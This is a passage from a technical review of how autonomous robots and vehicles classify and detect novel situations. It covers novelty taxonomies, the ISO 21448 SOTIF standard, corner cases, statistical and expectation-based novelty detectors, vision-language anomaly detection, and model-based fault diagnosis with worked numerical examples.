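Molineaux and colleagues admit that T-SAL also cannot express changes in what an agent can observe, such as a robot losing its GPS signal. Wray and colleagues sort situations outside an agent's design scope into three categories, and what the agent can observe is central to their classification.

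In an *out-of-distribution* situation, everything is of a familiar kind, but the agent has no experience with that combination of features and values. Wray and colleagues imagine a self-driving car trained on North American roads, where speed limits are typically below 100 miles per hour. Someone then asks it to drive much faster than that. The car can represent and measure speed, but its policy gives no reliable guidance for driving that fast.

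A situation is *out of designed-feature scope* if the sensors pick up the important information but the agent lacks the features to interpret it. An example is a lane-following system that has never encountered snow and has to drive on a snowy road. Its camera records the snow, but the system has no features for interpreting it.

In an *out-of-observation* situation, the system's sensors cannot detect the relevant information. A vehicle near an active volcano may be unable to tell lava from rock, so it will consider the same manoeuvres for both. According to Wray and colleagues, an agent's ability to survive and adapt is then quite limited.

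How a situation is classified can depend on its details. If the snow were deep enough to hide every lane marking and kerb, no camera image would contain the information the car needed, and the situation would be at least partly out of observation. Machine-learning researchers also tend to use "out of distribution" more broadly, for any input unlike the training data, which would include the snow. Wray and colleagues use the term inconsistently. Their introduction contrasts out-of-distribution situations with those outside the design scope, but their table lists them as one type of out-of-design-scope situation.

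They report that research on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, has focused far more on out-of-distribution situations than on missing features and missing observations.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

A system can be unprepared for an event because of how its specification was written years earlier. *A Taxonomy of Uncertainty for Dynamically Adaptive Systems*, by Ramirez, Jensen and Cheng (2012), classifies uncertainty by the stage of development at which it arises. A dynamically adaptive system is software that monitors itself and its surroundings and reconfigures itself while running. They define such a system as uncertain when incomplete or inconsistent knowledge prevents it from determining which of two or more possible states is true.

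One classification lists 26 sources of uncertainty: eight at the requirements stage, eight at the design stage and ten at run time. It illustrates them with a car that controls its own speed and steering.

At the requirements stage, the engineers specified that cruise control should switch off and alert the driver if it could not keep a safe distance. They did not specify whether lane keeping should switch off too. This is a missing requirement, so either behaviour would satisfy the specification.

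At the design stage, the team reused an existing cruise-control design with a fixed minimum distance between vehicles. Reuse saved work, but it meant nobody considered a longer distance, which might have been safer. Ramirez and colleagues call this an unexplored alternative.

The run-time example comes from an earlier case study, in which noisy sensors gave the car inconsistent readings. The car could not accurately calculate its speed or its distance from another vehicle, and in some scenarios the two collided.

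Uncertainty that engineers do not resolve at one stage passes to the next, and whatever remains when they deploy the system becomes the system's own problem. A single accident may therefore have sources at all three stages. Ramirez and colleagues also matched sources to known remedies, but their summary table gives no remedy for ten of the 26, and seven of those ten arise at run time. (The table dates from 2012, so it is a record of what was available then.)

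The taxonomy is much more detailed about sensors than about the world. It has separate entries for sensor noise, imprecision, inaccuracy and failure, but a single entry, "unpredictable environment", for every event that nobody could anticipate. An engineer could use it to find out why a robot misjudged a distance, but it puts an unexpected horse and a change in gravity in the same category.

### Known and unknown hazards on the road

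Car makers also have to judge how much danger remains from events they have not thought of. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, calls this area "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. ISO (2022) defines SOTIF as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies, which are shortcomings in a vehicle's specification or in the performance of its components. These hazards can arise even when nothing in the car has broken, unlike those from malfunctions, which the older standard ISO 26262 covers. For example, a camera may work as designed and still be unable to see far enough in fog.

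A functional insufficiency may do no harm until a particular circumstance exposes it. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that the standard calls such a circumstance a triggering condition. The fog would be the triggering condition for the camera's limited range.

Under the standard, engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they cause hazardous behaviour. This gives four areas, with the unknown hazardous scenarios in "Area 3". Engineers have to evaluate the risk from known scenarios explicitly. For unknown ones, according to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), they have to show by statistical testing that the risk is low enough. The size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, which can be a poor guide to risk because a thousand rare scenarios that each scratch a bumper may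 matter less than one common scenario that kills a pedestrian.

"Known" here means known to the analysts at the time of the analysis. A scenario leaves Area 3 when someone thinks of it or discovers it in testing, even though the road and the car have not changed.

The scheme is hard to use for measurement. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) reports that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but gives no method for determining how many hazardous scenarios there are or how often they occur. The line between hazardous and non-hazardous scenarios is also unclear because, as *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) points out, neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 defines "hazardous behaviour".

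### Corner cases in automated driving

Self-driving car researchers often call rare and difficult situations corner cases. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) sorts them into five levels, ordered by how hard they should in theory be to detect in camera images.

- *Pixel level*: part or all of the image is faulty. A leaf lands on the windscreen, or the setting sun blinds the camera.
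- *Domain level*: the general appearance or conventions of the surroundings change. A car from continental Europe comes out of the Channel Tunnel, and everyone is driving on the left.
- *Object level*: something unfamiliar appears, such as a bear in a residential street.
- *Scene level*: familiar things appear in an unusual place or quantity. A storm has blown a tree onto the road, or a demonstration fills it with people.
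- *Scenario level*: the difficulty only becomes apparent over a sequence of images. A pedestrian steps out from behind a parked trailer.

The scenario level also includes familiar but dangerous situations, such as overtaking a cyclist, and unfamiliar but harmless ones, such as joining a motorway for the first time. Breitenstein and colleagues consider only cameras. *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (2022) uses an extended version of their classification that also covers radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. This version replaces the pixel level with a hardware level, for faults such as dead pixels, and a physical level, for problems such as dirt on the lens.

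*A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) objects that such lists reflect what people find difficult and ignore what a system's training data contain. Its best example is the traffic jam, which Breitenstein and colleagues list as a scene-level anomaly. BMW and Daimler have sold cars that drive themselves only in traffic jams, so a jam is the normal case for those cars.

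They propose a definition based on the training data instead. Let $x$ be a sensor reading, such as an image, and $y$ its correct label. A new pair is a corner case if

$$P_D(x, y) \approx 0$$

where $P_D$ is the distribution of the training data. In a *semantic* corner case, an unfamiliar object appears in an otherwise ordinary image, so the label is the improbable part. In a *co-variate* corner case, such as fog, the labels are familiar but the whole image looks different. Adding foggy images to the training data means that fog is no longer a corner case.

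The definition answers the objection about traffic jams, but it needs some interpretation. No two photographs are identical, so if $P_D$ counted only exact matches with the training data, every new image would be a corner case. A practical detector has to estimate how close an image is to the training images and apply a threshold. The definition also applies to one sample at a time, so, as Schmidt and colleagues accept, it misses cases where the important information is not in the current image, such as a child hidden behind a parked car.

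### The blocked lane under each scheme

The table classifies the yard robot's blocked lane assuming that the object is of an unfamiliar kind and visible to the camera. ISO 21448 applies to road vehicles, so its row is only an analogy.

| Scheme | Label for the blocked lane | What would change the label |
|---|---|---|
| SAIL-ON categories | Objects | Relations, if the object is an ordinary pallet in an unusual place |
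| T-SAL, by Molineaux and colleagues | R-transformation that adds a type of object | T-transformation, if a familiar object simply starts the run in the lane |
| Design scope, by Wray and colleagues | Out of designed-feature scope | Out of observation, if the object is clear plastic that no sensor can detect |
| Sources of uncertainty, by Ramirez and colleagues | Unpredictable environment, at run time | Missing requirement, if nobody specified what to do when the only lane is blocked |
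| ISO 21448 | Unknown, and hazardous if the robot would drive into the object | Unknown but not hazardous, if the robot would stop safely |
| Corner-case levels, by Breitenstein and colleagues | Object level | Scene level, if the object is familiar, like the fallen tree |
| Training data, by Schmidt and colleagues | Semantic corner case | Not a corner case, if the training data include similar objects in similar places |

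Some rows allow more than one label. Something unpredictable can block the lane and also expose a missing requirement. Several alternatives in the right-hand column depend on facts the robot doesn't have when it first stops, such as whether the thing under the tarpaulin is a pallet. An engineer reading the logs the next day is in a much better position to fill in the table.

### Generating tests, choosing a response and assigning responsibility

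The SAIL-ON categories are most useful for generating tests, because researchers who use them are less likely to test only one kind of change. Gamage and colleagues report that an earlier test set based on Minecraft covered only new objects, and that a Monopoly simulator covered only the first three categories. They combined one novelty from each of the eight categories with each of five physical tasks, such as rolling or sliding an object into a target, and used a program to generate 350 game levels for each of the 40 combinations. Because every novelty appears in every task, researchers can tell whether an agent struggles with upside-down gravity in general or only when it has to roll something.

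Eight examples cannot represent every possible change in eight categories. The categories also overlap, so it is risky to compare results from teams that sorted their novelties differently. Teams could avoid the disagreement over labels by publishing the exact transformations they used. The corner-case levels have a more practical use, because Breitenstein and colleagues wrote their examples as scenes that people can go out and film.

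The categories of Wray and colleagues are more useful for choosing a response. An agent that represents speed but is moving faster than it has before can slow down to a speed it has experienced. An agent that lacks a feature for snow may need knowledge from elsewhere, and a vehicle that cannot detect lava near a volcano needs another sensor or a warning from someone else. The vehicle cannot classify its own situation as out-of-observation, because its sensors register only rock, but its designers can use the category to decide where to deploy it or what sensors to add.

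Wray and colleagues also criticise programs that choose a response based only on the type of novelty. A robot should brake immediately if it is moving fast and is two metres from an unknown object, but it should look carefully at the same object if it is standing still. The robot therefore also needs to know how much time it has and what is at stake.

ISO 21448 and the taxonomy by Ramirez and colleagues are better suited to finding out whose work needs to change. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) explains the standard's distinction between specification insufficiencies, where the specification is incomplete, and performance insufficiencies, where the technology is not capable enough. If nobody specified what the yard robot should do when its only lane is blocked, the people who wrote the requirements need to revise them. If the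 specification told it to stop for any obstacle but its camera missed a sheet of plastic, the problem is in the camera or the software that interprets its images.

The Arizona delivery robot that stayed put during a police operation did what its owners intended, so better sensors alone would not have helped. It needed a rule to leave when the police told it to, and a way to understand the order.

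## Noticing that the world has changed

A robot can react to an event before classifying it, but it first needs some sign that the event has happened. Researchers have built two main kinds of detector. Statistical detectors measure how much an input differs from the training data. Expectation-based detectors predict what the robot should observe next, then compare the prediction with what it does observe.

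### Scoring how unusual an input is

Liu, Robertson and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents*, give a general recipe for a distance-based score. The agent turns an input $x$ into an internal representation $h(x)$, usually a list of numbers. A function $\mu$ measures how far this is from the training examples $D_{tr}^i$ of each known class $i$, and the smallest result is the novelty score:

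$$\mu(x) = \min_i \, \mu\big(h(x), h(D_{tr}^i)\big)$$

The input counts as novel if the score reaches a threshold $\gamma$. When the examples of each class form a bell curve around an average, the distance from that average can serve as $\mu$.

A detector can notice a new kind of object only if the features it measures distinguish that object from familiar ones. Suppose the program that sorts images into pedestrians, bicycles and forklifts measures length from front to back. Pedestrians average 0.5 metres with a standard deviation of 0.1, bicycles 1.8 metres with 0.1, and forklifts 3.6 metres with 0.2. A horse 2.4 metres long is 19 standard deviations from the average pedestrian and 6 from the average bicycle and forklift. Its score is the smallest of these distances, 6, which is well above a threshold of, say, 3. But if the program measured height, and pedestrians averaged 1.7 metres with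 a standard deviation of 0.1, a horse 1.6 metres tall would score no more than 1 and would not be flagged.

A confidence-based score uses the classifier's own output instead. Most image classifiers give each known class $k$ a probability, and the score is whatever the most probable class leaves over:

$$c(x) = 1 - \max_k \, p(k \mid x)$$

If the classifier gives the horse probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the score is 0.5, which is high. The score takes almost no extra computation, because the classifier already computes the probabilities. However, the probabilities of the known classes must add up to one, so the classifier can't assign any probability to "none of these". If it gives the horse a probability of 0.97 of being a pedestrian, the score is 0.03, the same as it might be for a real pedestrian.

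Engineers can set either threshold using ordinary data alone, by running the detector on inputs that were not part of its training and choosing the score that only 1% of them exceed. This fixes the false-alarm rate for as long as ordinary conditions stay the same, but engineers still don't know how many novelties the detector will catch. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2023) objects that choosing a good threshold requires at least some implicit foreknowledge of the anomalies to come, which designers lack. An input may also score high because it is rare, like a royal flush in poker, rather than new.

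A robot can also apply this kind of score to actions it has not taken yet. In *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, Jing and Boularias (2025) check a simulated robot's candidate plans with a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct its training data. The check is meant to steer the robot away from plans that would take its learned model of the world too far from the model's training data, where predictions become unreliable.

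Statistical detectors have particular trouble when every object is familiar but the combination is not. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023) put a lorry carrying a traffic light, and a billboard showing a stop sign, beside the route of a simulated car. The car's planner obeyed the signs and lights that it detected. In every such case the car stopped somewhere unsafe, such as in the middle of a junction or on a motorway. A detector that scores objects one at a time would flag nothing here, and an anomaly score based on confidence could even be unusually low, because the stop sign on the billboard is perfectly clear.

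### Comparing the world with a prediction

The second group of detectors came from research on planning. A planning program describes each action by its preconditions (what must be true beforehand) and its effects, so an agent can check after each action whether the effects occurred.

Molineaux, Klenk and Aha (2010), in *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*, built checks of this kind into a wider process they called goal-driven autonomy. Their agent, ARTUE (Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events), worked in a Navy training simulation. *Expectations for agents with goal-driven autonomy* (Dannenhauer, Muñoz-Avila and Cox, 2020) describes the process as a four-step cycle in which the agent detects a discrepancy between what it expected and what it observes, explains the discrepancy, formulates new goals if necessary, and selects which goals to pursue. For example, if a convoy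 delivering equipment comes across an unknown vessel, it could give up the delivery and return to port, or wait while its escorts identify the vessel. Older methods of plan repair would only have looked for another way to make the delivery.

Defining what the agent should expect is surprisingly hard. *Is Everything Going According to Plan?* (Muñoz-Avila, Dannenhauer and Reifsnyder, 2019) compares several definitions, using one agent that has to switch on some beacons and another that has to cross muddy ground. The table applies four of these definitions to both agents.

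| Expectation | What the agent checks | An opponent switches off a beacon some time after the agent lit it | Mud appears away from the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | The effects of the last action and the preconditions of the next | Misses it | No alarm |
| State | The whole state that the plan predicted | Alarm | Needless alarm |
| Informed | The accumulated effects of all actions so far | Alarm | No alarm |
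| Goal regression | Everything that the goal and the rest of the plan still require | Alarm | No alarm |

An agent using goal regression would also flag mud further along the route if its plan lists firm ground as a precondition for moving. An agent with informed expectations would keep going until a move failed. But goal regression needs a complete plan and an explicit goal, and some agents plan only a few steps ahead.

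Checking also takes time and power if the agent has to point a camera or drive somewhere to look. In the experiments that Muñoz-Avila and colleagues summarise, agents with informed expectations used fewer resources for sensing than agents that checked the whole state, and still achieved all their goals. Dannenhauer and colleagues prove that minimising the resources used for sensing is PSPACE-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient method for every case, so practical agents have to use approximate rules.

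When an expectation concerns a number, an interval works better than an exact value. Suppose a vehicle has between 40 and 42 litres of fuel and the next leg should use 5. It should then expect to have between 35 and 37 litres left after the leg, and a reading of 33 is a discrepancy. Dannenhauer and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle that used bounds like these so that small variations in its motion would not make it reconsider its goals.

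Researchers still use this approach. In *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (2026), designers write the expected effects into each action's definition as name-value pairs, and a monitor compares these with the environment after the action. Designers can therefore choose which effects matter most without changing the planner, but the monitor will miss a change in any effect they left out.

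A mismatch can mean different things. If a familiar kind of tree appears in a new place, the agent that Muhammad and colleagues built for a crafting game updates its records. It treats an observation as a more serious novelty if it contains something the agent has never encountered or contradicts a specific prediction. A single failed prediction shows that the agent's knowledge is wrong or incomplete in a game where every action has one fixed result, but in a world with some randomness, it may show only that the agent was slightly wrong about the odds.

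### Adding up small discrepancies

Where observations are noisy, a detector can add up discrepancies over time. A standard method for this is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. If $e_t$ is the prediction error at step $t$, the running total is

$$S_t = \max(0, \; S_{t-1} + e_t - \Delta)$$

and the detector raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $\lambda$. The drift $\Delta$ is an allowance for ordinary error, which the detector subtracts at every step.

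Suppose a yard robot usually misjudges its braking distance by 0.1 metres, and its engineers set the drift at 0.3 and the threshold at 1. A single error of 0.9 lifts the total to 0.6, but three ordinary readings bring it back to zero. If the yard ices over and every error is 0.6, the total rises by 0.3 each time and passes the threshold on the fourth stop. A lasting change that raised the error only to 0.25 would never trigger an alarm, because 0.25 is less than the drift.

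Zollicoffer and colleagues describe an earlier detector of this type, RIQN, in which several learned models predict the next observation and CUSUM accumulates the differences between the predictions and the actual observations. Users have to tune its threshold and drift for each environment. Zollicoffer and colleagues avoid this tuning by basing the comparison on the agent's world model, a neural network that predicts how the world will respond to an action.

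Their model estimates the current state from two sources, the history so far and the latest image. They compare this full estimate with three poorer ones, which use only the history, only the image, or neither. Let $D$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The detector reports no novelty as long as

$$D_{\text{history}} + D_{\text{image}} \le D_{\text{neither}}$$

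In a familiar world, the history and the image each give a good estimate on their own, so the left side is small. An estimate that uses neither is far off. If lava appears in a simulated grid that never had any, the history leads the model to expect plain floor, so $D_{\text{history}}$ jumps and the inequality fails.

The method still depends on how well the model has learned. Early in training, the inequality fails for every input, so the detector flags them all as novel. Zollicoffer and colleagues report that their method outperforms RIQN and traditional detectors in grid worlds, Atari games and simulated robot control. They also reject the simpler idea of waiting for the agent's rewards to fall, because by then it may be too late to recover.

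### How many alarms are real?

Zollicoffer and colleagues collected 300 episodes in each changed environment, and every episode contained a novelty. In normal use, novelties may be very rare, in which case most alarms will be false even if the detector is good.

The following figures are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose that 1 decision in 10,000 meets a real novelty, and that the detector catches 95% of novelties and gives a false alarm on 1% of ordinary decisions. A million decisions will then include 100 novelties, of which the detector catches 95. The other 999,900 decisions will produce 9,999 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

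$$\frac{95}{95 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.0094$$

or about 1 in 106. A robot that makes one decision per second would stop for nothing about every 100 seconds, and its owners would probably switch the detector off.

Repeated readings help a great deal. Suppose the detector takes three readings for each decision, a novelty lasts through all three, and the errors in the readings are independent.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Novelties caught, out of 100 | False alarms per million decisions | Share of alarms that are real |
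|---|---|---|---|
| One reading is positive | 95 | 9,999 | 1 in 106 |
| At least two of three are positive | 99 | 298 | 1 in 4 |
| All three are positive | 86 | 1 | 99 in 100 |

The middle rule catches more novelties than a single reading and removes 97% of the false alarms. Requiring all three readings removes nearly every false alarm but misses 14 novelties instead of 5.

In practice the gain would be smaller, because errors are rarely independent. Three photographs through a dirty lens will all show the same dirt, so a second sensor would help more than a second photograph. (How a robot can check its own lens is a matter for the next section.)

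Waiting for more readings also means the machine travels further before it reacts. If readings are half a second apart, two more of them take a second. In that time a yard robot moving at 1.5 metres per second covers 1.5 metres, but a car at 30 metres per second covers 30, and it may not have that much room. One compromise is to slow down at the first positive reading and wait for confirmation before doing anything more drastic.

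### Asking a model whether a scene makes sense

Cases such as the traffic light on the lorry are called semantic anomalies. Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?*, define one as a scene in which two objects $o_i$ and $o_j$ have a relationship $R$ that is not in the set $\mathcal{C}$ of relationships expected on the road:

$$\exists \, (o_i, o_j) : R(o_i, o_j) \notin \mathcal{C}$$

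A lorry may stand next to a traffic light, but it should not carry one. Nobody can write out all of $\mathcal{C}$, so researchers rely on the general knowledge in a language model. Early systems gave a text-only model a list of the objects in the scene, but a list containing "lorry" and "traffic light" doesn't show whether the lorry is carrying the traffic light.

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) tried a faster method on the same simulated scenes. It used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together for similar images or texts, to look for scenes unlike those from ordinary drives. This method also relies on distance scores, but embeddings capture more of a scene's meaning. Embeddings of the raw scene descriptions alone did not outperform GPT-4V, a model that could reason about the image step by step.

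Vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, can identify where a traffic light is but do not always treat its location as anomalous. *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025) gives examples in which GPT-4o classified a stop sign on a billboard as normal, describing it as a useful safety reminder. In another case, it correctly classified a lorry with a traffic light as anomalous, but only because the lorry was out of line.

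Brusnicki and colleagues found that more structured questions help models detect anomalous scenes. Their system, SAVANT, first asks a model to describe four aspects of the image separately: the street, the signs and signals, anything that can move, and the weather and light. It then gives the model the image and the four descriptions and asks whether the scene is anomalous. They tested more than 30 models on real driving photographs. The table shows some of the results.

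| Model and method | Anomalies caught | Accuracy | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, one direct question | 77% | 83% | 28.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one direct question | 70% | 85% | 24.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, one direct question | 62% | 73% | 2.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, SAVANT with optimised prompts | 90% | 88% | 17.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, one direct question | 48% | 55% | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B after further training, one direct question | 91% | 94% | 0.08 |

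A car moving at 30 metres per second would travel more than 500 metres while Gemini answered the SAVANT questions. Brusnicki and colleagues therefore used SAVANT to label about 10,000 photographs, had people correct some of the labels, and trained the small Qwen model on the result. That model takes less than a tenth of a second and can run on local hardware. The structured questions alone did not help every model, and they made the smallest one tried, with 3 billion parameters, less accurate.

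The small model may have beaten GPT-5 partly because its training and test photographs came from the same collection. It could learn from the training photographs what the labellers counted as anomalous, whereas GPT-5 received only a one-line question. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

A bigger problem for everyday use is that about half of the test photographs contained an anomaly. The trained model's scores imply that it raised a false alarm on roughly 3% of the ordinary ones. If 1 photograph in 10,000 contained an anomaly, as in the earlier illustration, only about 1 alarm in 330 would be real. The photographs are also single frames, so the test doesn't show whether the model could spot an anomaly that depends on motion.

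*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) tested several models on real driving cases and suggests using them to complement a car's other systems, though it gives only qualitative results. The false-alarm rate and the response times of the larger models support that more modest role.

### Changes that only show when something moves

Some novelties change how an object behaves but not how it looks. For example, a crate may be twice as heavy as it appears. A detector has no evidence of such a change until the agent touches the object or watches something else touch it.

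*The Difficulty of Novelty Detection in Open-World Physical Domains* (Pinto, Xue and colleagues, 2021) proposes a measure for predicting how hard such changes are to detect in Angry Birds. The measure is the average of two scores, each between 0 and 1.

The first score is for a player who picks targets at random. If 10 objects are within reach and hitting 2 of them would make a changed object move in a way that reveals the change, a shot has a 0.8 chance of revealing nothing. The program divides this chance by the number of birds available, so with three birds the score is about 0.27. If no first shot can reveal anything, the program adds 1 for that shot, simulates the most informative hit and repeats the calculation for the next bird. The second score is for a player who always chooses the most informative target. It is 0 if the first shot reveals the change, one third if it takes two of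 three birds, and 1 if no shot does.

Whether a shot reveals a change depends on what changed. A player can detect a change in a block's friction only if the block slides rather than just falls. No player, however good, can detect a change to an object that no shot can reach or disturb.

Pinto and colleagues tested the measure on 20 volunteers, because no suitable AI agents were publicly available. The volunteers practised on 10 ordinary levels for as long as they liked, then played 15 changed levels once each. In some levels the pigs fell more slowly, in others wooden blocks were four times as bouncy, and in the rest stone blocks were five times as hard to destroy. The researchers had already graded every level as easy, medium or hard.

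Players detected each of the three changes most often in the easy levels and least often in the hard ones. Every player noticed the slow-falling pigs in the easy levels, but nobody did in the hard levels, so whether players notice a change can depend on where the objects stand. The number of shots players needed also mostly matched the prediction. The exception was the tougher stone, which took fewer shots to detect in medium levels than in easy ones, apparently because some players fired extra shots to make sure.

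The study was small, and the players knew that they were looking for a change. All 15 test levels contained one, so the study couldn't measure false alarms. Each change affected every object of its kind, which should be easier to notice than a single odd block. The measure rates a doubled mass and a tripled mass as equally difficult, and it can't predict what a falling object will do where it lands. Because it requires full knowledge of the change, it can help people design fair tests, but a robot can't use it to check whether it has missed one.

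A robot can, however, choose actions for the evidence they will produce. Suppose a yard robot thinks it equally likely that the box in its lane is empty or full of bricks. A gentle push would move an empty box 95% of the time and a full one 5% of the time. If the box moves, the probability that it is empty rises to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.05} = 0.95$$

If the box stays put, the probability falls to 0.05. Another photograph from the same spot would leave it at 0.5, because both kinds of box look the same. A useful probe is therefore one whose expected result differs between the explanations the robot is considering.

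Muhammad and colleagues build this into their agent as exploration goals. When an axe first appears in the crafting game, the agent can work out from its existing rules that the axe is a material object and can probably be picked up. But it has no way to know from those rules that the axe will break materials nothing else can, so it has to set itself the goal of trying the axe, or ask someone.

Probing can't reveal a change that affects none of the robot's sensors, and it can cause damage. A push that is harmless to an empty box may smash a crate of glass, so the robot should start with the probe that would do the least damage if its guess is wrong, such as driving round to look at the other side.

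## Checking the system's own components

A dark shape in a yard robot's view of its lane may be an unfamiliar object or mud on the lens. Detectors of change in the world raise an alarm either way, so the robot still has to determine which it is. If it mistakes an object for mud, it may drive into the object, while the opposite mistake may leave it waiting all day for the lane to clear.

A robot could distinguish mud on its camera lens from an object in its lane by turning the camera, because the object would shift across the image and the mud would not. Other faults are harder to isolate.

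### State and history

Marron and colleagues recommend that systems have self-reflection, the ability to recognise their own state and history and use them when deciding what to do. A fly that keeps hitting the same window pane lacks this ability. A robot with self-reflection would notice that it has been in this state before, or that its last action did not work, and would try something else. It could also search its event logs for actions that worked in similar situations.

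Their example of a robot that could have used self-reflection comes from a video of a DARPA competition in 2015. A robot from MIT tries to step out of a vehicle that is still moving, begins to shake, and falls. Marron and colleagues suggest that the robot might have avoided the fall if it had sensed the forward motion or the shaking. (They are judging from the video, so this is an informed guess.)

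Another recommendation is for a system to confirm that its components work before it needs them. A yard robot could test its reverse gear before entering a lane too narrow to turn around in. Such a test only shows that the component worked at that time and under those conditions. A lens that was clean when tested in the morning, for example, may be muddy by noon.

### Finding the smallest set of faults

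Model-based diagnosis is a more systematic way to find a fault. Engineers write a model of how each component behaves when it works, and a program combines these models to predict the sensor readings. If the actual readings contradict the prediction, at least one component is not behaving normally. The program then looks for the smallest sets of faults consistent with the readings.

Suppose a yard robot measures its speed with three sensors. A wheel sensor counts turns of the wheels, a lidar measures how fast the walls approach, and a camera tracks the ground. Each is accurate to within 0.1 metres per second when it works, so two working sensors can differ by at most 0.2. One morning the wheel sensor reads 1.5, the lidar 0.2 and the camera 0.3.

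The wheel sensor disagrees with the lidar, so at least one of those two is faulty. It also disagrees with the camera, so at least one of that pair is faulty too. The lidar and the camera agree. A diagnosis has to include a component from each conflicting pair, which leaves two minimal answers:

$$\{\text{wheel sensor}\} \quad \text{or} \quad \{\text{lidar}, \text{camera}\}$$

If each sensor is faulty 1% of the time, independently of the others, the probability that only the wheel sensor is faulty is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.0098. The probability that only the other two are faulty is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.0001. The first case is therefore 99 times as likely as the second. The true ratio is even higher, because the two faulty sensors would also have to report the same wrong speed.

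But perhaps the yard has iced over, and the wheels really are spinning at that rate while the robot barely moves. The model of the wheel sensor contained a hidden assumption that the tyres grip the ground. If the engineers list grip as a separate item that can fail, the program finds a third minimal answer, {grip}. The robot can then stop its wheels and recheck the reading. A sensor stuck at 1.5 will still read 1.5, while a healthy one will drop to zero. This method can therefore allow for both a broken sensor and unusual conditions in the world, but only if someone has included those conditions in the model.

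Livingstone is a well-known early example. It was the diagnostic part of Remote Agent, software that NASA tested on the Deep Space 1 spacecraft in May 1999. Engineers simulated several faults, including a sensor that gave false readings, and Livingstone identified them. The method suits spacecraft because their builders can describe how each valve and switch should behave, whereas nobody can write a comparable description of how a neural network should respond to every image.

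*A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) adapts the idea to perception. Its method predicts what the perception system would output under each possible fault, and uses the robot's control inputs to make faults easier to detect and tell apart, much as stopping the wheels does. It covers errors in algorithms as well as broken hardware.

A fault at an early stage of perception can spread to later stages. *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (2026) studies this by injecting errors into a simulated vehicle's object detection and recording the errors that follow in localization, the stage that works out where the objects are. A localization module can therefore give wrong positions without being faulty itself, in which case replacing it would not help.

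### Asking whether an output makes sense

A monitor can check whether a component's output is plausible even when nobody can model the component's inner workings. Gilpin's *Reasonableness Monitors* proposes that each part of a machine should be able to explain the behaviour of the parts it works with. If no explanation can be found, that is evidence that a part has failed or been subverted, or that communication between parts is faulty.

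*Anomaly Detection Through Explanations* (Gilpin, 2020) describes how such a monitor works. Suppose an image-captioning program outputs "a mailbox crosses the street". The monitor looks up "cross" in ConceptNet, a public network of everyday concepts, and finds that it is a kind of movement. One of the monitor's rules requires anything that moves by itself to be a person, an animal or a vehicle. A mailbox is none of these, so the monitor labels the caption unreasonable and gives the broken rule as the reason. If the caption adds "in a hurricane", the label changes, because a hurricane can push a mailbox. Gilpin had to enter hurricanes and a few other extreme conditions by hand.

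Another version of the monitor checks a vehicle's plans against traffic rules. A script extracted 221 rules from the Massachusetts driver's manual, and Gilpin cut them to 90. The monitor judged all 24 of her test cases correctly, but these covered only the combinations of four traffic-light states, three manoeuvres, and the presence or absence of a pedestrian. She expects that a working vehicle may need more complex rules.

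Her full system, Anomaly Detection through Explanations, places a monitor around each of three subsystems: vision, lidar, and the controls for braking, steering and power. It translates their outputs into a common language, and each monitor gives a verdict with reasons. An explanation synthesizer resolves conflicts between these reasons using a list of priorities, with passenger safety at the top. It gives less weight to a subsystem with an unreasonable output but does not ignore it completely.

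The result depends heavily on how the designer defines safety. Gilpin's rule requires the vehicle to keep a steady speed and direction and to face no threats. It defines a threat as a large, moving object close to the vehicle, so a lorry parked across the lane does not count as one.

To test the system, Gilpin inserted errors into nuScenes, a collection of driving data from Boston and Singapore. She altered half of the objects in each frame, giving each one either a wrong label or a different size. The table gives the results as shares of all objects, averaged over ten runs.

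| Method | Correct | False alarms | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report every subsystem's errors | 85.6% | 7.1% | 7.3% |
| Always prefer one subsystem | 88.9% | 7.9% | 3.2% |
| Synthesizer with the safety priority | 93.5% | 4.8% | 1.7% |

The synthesizer did best, but it raised false alarms on 4.8% of all objects, which is 9.6% of the unscrambled ones. One of the example frames contains 69 objects. At that rate, the system would raise six or seven false alarms on an error-free frame of that size.

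Gilpin also asked 100 people to rate how convincing the individual monitors' explanations were, and the average rating was 3.94 out of 5. These ratings don't show that the explanations were true or would help anyone repair a car. The 2024 review *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* points out that the system-wide explanations were not tested in a user study.

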